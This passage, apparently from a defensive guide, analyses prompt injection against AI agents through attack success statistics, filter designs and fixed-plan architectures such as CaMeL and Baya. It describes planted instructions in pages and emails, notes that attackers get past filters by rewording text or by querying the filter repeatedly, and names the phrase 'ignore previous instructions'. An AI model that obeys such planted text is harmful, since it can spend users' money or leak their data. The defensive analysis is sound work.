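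Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. This doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 is as resistant as Fable 5.1. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Resistance may be improving in cheaper models too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a gain for Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model that kept the travel website's bill low in the section on costs.

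### Why a low rate may still be too high

A rate of 0.1% per attempt sounds safe, but a busy agent may face many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The busy travel website runs 90,000 searches a month. If one search in 1,000 returned an attack that could work on an agent, the website would face 90 attempts a month, or 1,080 a year. That rate is an assumption, because it is very uncertain how many hostile pages agents encounter.

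| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 66% |
| 1% | 60% | More than 99.9% |

One successful attack a year may be acceptable for an assistant that only recommends events, but it would be much harder to accept for an agent that can spend a customer's money.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate what an attacker gains by trying repeatedly in the same situation. According to The Decoder, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in 4.7% of cases. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

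An average can also hide a danger, because 0.1% could mean that every attack works once in 1,000 tries or that one attack in 1,000 works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the successful attack can put it on as many pages as they like. Anthropic makes a similar point about email, where an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The attacker can also look for a successful attack in private by testing on a publicly available model, so the agent's owner may never see the failed attempts.

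The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, but this doesn't rule out a successful attack. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of about 2% would still produce this result roughly one time in fourteen.

Real attackers also choose their targets, whereas Gray Swan used attacks that people had written for other models. Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets in the competitions, because the attacks are often tailored to the targeted models, which usually do worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but an attacker who spent a month on Fable 5.1 alone would probably have a success rate above 1.0%.

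### Filters that screen what comes back

A filter can check a tool's output before the model reads it, which works only if planted instructions look different from the surrounding text. Another kind of filter checks the model's next action before the runtime carries it out, so it depends on harmful actions looking different from the ones the user wanted.

The simplest filters search for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this approach fragile when used alone, because an attacker can change the spelling, characters or language and keep the meaning. Other filters use a model to judge what a passage means. These can recognise new wording, but they have trouble with malicious text that fits the page it appears on. For example, the fake Python library in the section on web pages offered a paid licence as the way to clear an error. Real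 software companies sell licences too, so a filter would have to check whether the library exists.

Anthropic uses both kinds of check. In many of its products, one filter flags passages in tool results that look like injected instructions. In the default mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, a second filter blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

If two filters each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, one attack in 100 would get through both. In practice some of their mistakes will coincide. For example, a page that looks like ordinary documentation may lead to a $3 payment that looks like an ordinary purchase. Two filters that examine different things should still catch more attacks than two that both examine the page.

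Results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much safeguards can add in a difficult setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it controlled a graphical interface had these success rates:

| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A developer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting this model control a screen. Attacks on newer models succeed much less often even before safeguards are added, so the safeguards have fewer attacks left to stop.

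Filters that did well on fixed sets of attacks have often done worse against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker who can query a filter can keep rewriting a passage until it gets through.

False alarms are another problem, because nearly all search results are harmless. Suppose the busy travel website's filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. With 90 attacks in 90,000 monthly searches, it would flag 81 attacks and about 900 harmless results. About one flagged result in twelve would be an attack. The runtime could discard every flagged result, since the assistant can usually find another event. For an agent that needs one particular page, each false alarm means a failed task or a question for the user.

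A filter that is itself a language model also adds a charge for everything it reads, and an attacker can try to overload it.

The companies that build these defences don't present them as complete. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

### Fixing the plan before reading

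An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the results so far, in a loop called ReAct, so an attacker's text in those results can influence every later choice. Another kind of agent chooses all its actions before reading any results.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is an early example. Before the agent contacts any outside service, a language model turns the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy, into a complete program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The program can copy, compare or print this data, but it doesn't treat it as instructions.

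Suppose a user asks such an agent to list the senders of today's emails, and one email contains an order to forward all messages to a stranger. The agent's program only reads the senders and prints them, and the email can't add a step that forwards anything. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, because the model that wrote the program never sees the email.

The design assumes that the planner knows in advance what each tool does. Chow, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) that earlier systems of this kind worked only with a small, well-defined set of tools. Websites are harder to plan for because the effect of a click depends on the page, and many buttons appear only after an earlier click.

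Their own agent, Baya, deals with this by giving the planner a list of operations for each website, which the researchers wrote by hand. The entry for a shop's product search, for example, lists what the operation needs, returns and changes, and how it can fail. Where a site's API lacked an operation, the researchers wrote code that performs it through the site's pages. GitLab, a site for sharing code, has 1,028 API operations, so the planner searches a catalogue instead of reading them all.

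For each request, a coding model without network access writes a Python program and tests it on invented replies. A separate process then runs the program on the live website. If the program fails, the coding model receives an error message and can revise the program up to three times. An attacker could use this message to reach the planner, so Baya includes only technical details, such as the name of a missing field, and excludes anything from the website's content.

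Some tasks, such as summarising reviews, require a language model to read what a website returns. For these, the program can call a model that has no tools and can only return a value. It did so in 11 of 627 runs. In the other 616 (98.2%), no retrieved content reached a model while the program was running.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ordinary agents on 581 tasks across four test websites, including a shop and a forum, using three models. To test security, they ran 84 attacks on two of the sites, also with three models.

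| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its actions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser and API | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

The attack rates for the ordinary agents count any step towards the attacker's aim, whether or not the attack succeeded. Attackers fully achieved their aim with only one combination of model, agent and website, in two of 36 attacks (5.6%). The test therefore doesn't show that Baya would prevent many completed attacks. The stronger argument for Baya is that its protection should also hold against new attacks, as long as its own software works correctly.

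Baya's higher success rate is surprising, since restrictions usually make an agent less capable. The researchers suggest that focused operations are easier to use than a general browser, and that current models are good at writing whole programs. The advantage varied widely by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 81.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.0% for the better ordinary agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap was only 2.4 percentage points, and the ordinary agent with API access outperformed Baya on both shopping sites.

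A model that already resists attacks may gain little from the design. In the security test on the forum, Sonnet 4.6 with browser and API access took no step towards any attacker's aim and completed 91.7% of its users' tasks. With Baya, it was equally safe but completed only 61.1%.

Baya costs about twice as much as the ordinary agent with API access and takes almost four times as long, mainly because it writes and tests a new program for every request. These figures exclude the work of preparing each website and keeping its list of operations up to date. Reusing programs for common requests would reduce the cost.

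Untrusted Content Masking, another secure design, hides the parts of a page that strangers wrote and has a separate model read them when necessary. It also resisted all 48 attacks on GitLab, but it was even more expensive, at about $4 per task, and completed 75.3% of the ordinary GitLab tasks, compared with Baya's 92.9%.

### The travel assistant with a fixed plan

The travel assistant suits this approach well because it has only two outside tools and their effects are known. For a question about Saturday in Philadelphia, the planner could write this program:

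1. Get the forecast for Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, on Saturday.
2. If the weather code means a thunderstorm, search for "indoor events Philadelphia Saturday". Otherwise, search for "outdoor events Philadelphia Saturday".
3. Give the results to a model without tools and have it choose three events.
4. Show the user the events and the forecast.

The forecast determines which of the two searches runs, but the planner wrote both queries before the forecast arrived. If a page in the results contains an order to keep searching or to look up something else, the program still runs one search and stops. Because the queries were written before the assistant read any page, a planted sentence also can't add the user's cancer treatment to them.

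The planner could still include the treatment in a query on its own if the user had mentioned it. But the user or a filter can now check every possible query before the program runs. Approving the whole program once would give the user more information than approving "DuckDuckGo" by name, and would be less tiring than approving each call.

A fixed plan could also lower the bill. By the figures in the section on costs, an ordinary run with one forecast and three searches uses 40,000 input tokens. A program with three fixed searches would need one model call to plan and one to read the results. If the program reduced the forecast to a single line, the two calls would use about 13,000 tokens. Baya's experience suggests that writing and testing a program from scratch could cost far more than this saves. The travel website would do better to write one program in advance and fill in the city and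 date for each visitor.

The third step is still exposed, because a model reads text written by strangers. A hotel could get its own brunch into the list by planting a sentence in its web page. The runtime can limit the damage by accepting only events whose web addresses appeared in the search results. This keeps a planted sentence from sending the user to an address outside those results, but it doesn't check whether the brunch belongs in the list.

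### What a fixed plan leaves open

Chow and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who adds actions to a task and one who changes its outcome. Baya is meant to stop only the first. In their example of the second, a seller plants text that persuades an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted, but the agent still makes one purchase, as planned. False information and attacks meant to exhaust resources are also outside Baya's scope.

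A false forecast affects the travel assistant in the same way, because the program can search for the wrong kind of event while still following its plan. The planner could add a step that compares the forecast with one from a second weather service, but it has to do so before the program starts.

Baya also assumes that the people who run a website are honest and that attacks come from others, such as reviewers, sellers and advertisers. On the open web, the owner of a page is often the attacker. The travel assistant can avoid this problem by trusting only the search service's interface and treating every result as data. This doesn't work for an agent that has to log in, fill in forms or buy something on an unfamiliar website, because nobody has checked that site's operations in advance.

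Some requests can't have a fixed plan. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. Asking an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page is similar. An earlier analysis found no such requests in the benchmark the researchers used. It classified 81% of the tasks as solvable with ordinary code and the other 19% as needing a model only to interpret text. Real requests, though, are often less well defined than benchmark tasks.

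Open-ended research is difficult for a similar reason. A program can search for festivals and then look up the opening hours of the first five it finds. Text from a page can then enter the later queries, but it can't change which tools are used or how many searches are run. But if one festival has been cancelled, a good researcher might look up why, find that it has moved to another city and check the trains. A planner is unlikely to foresee all these steps. Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent should then go back to the user for a new request, which is safe but slow.

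They still prefer an ordinary agent for exploratory tasks, websites that change often and work that spans many sites, which together cover much of what people do with web search. For such work, a developer has to rely on the model's training and filters, but can limit the harm by giving the research agent no private data and no tools except search.

A second agent with a fixed plan could then use the findings as data, for instance to book a hotel. A planted page might still have determined which hotel the first agent found, so the program should show the user the hotel and the price before it pays.
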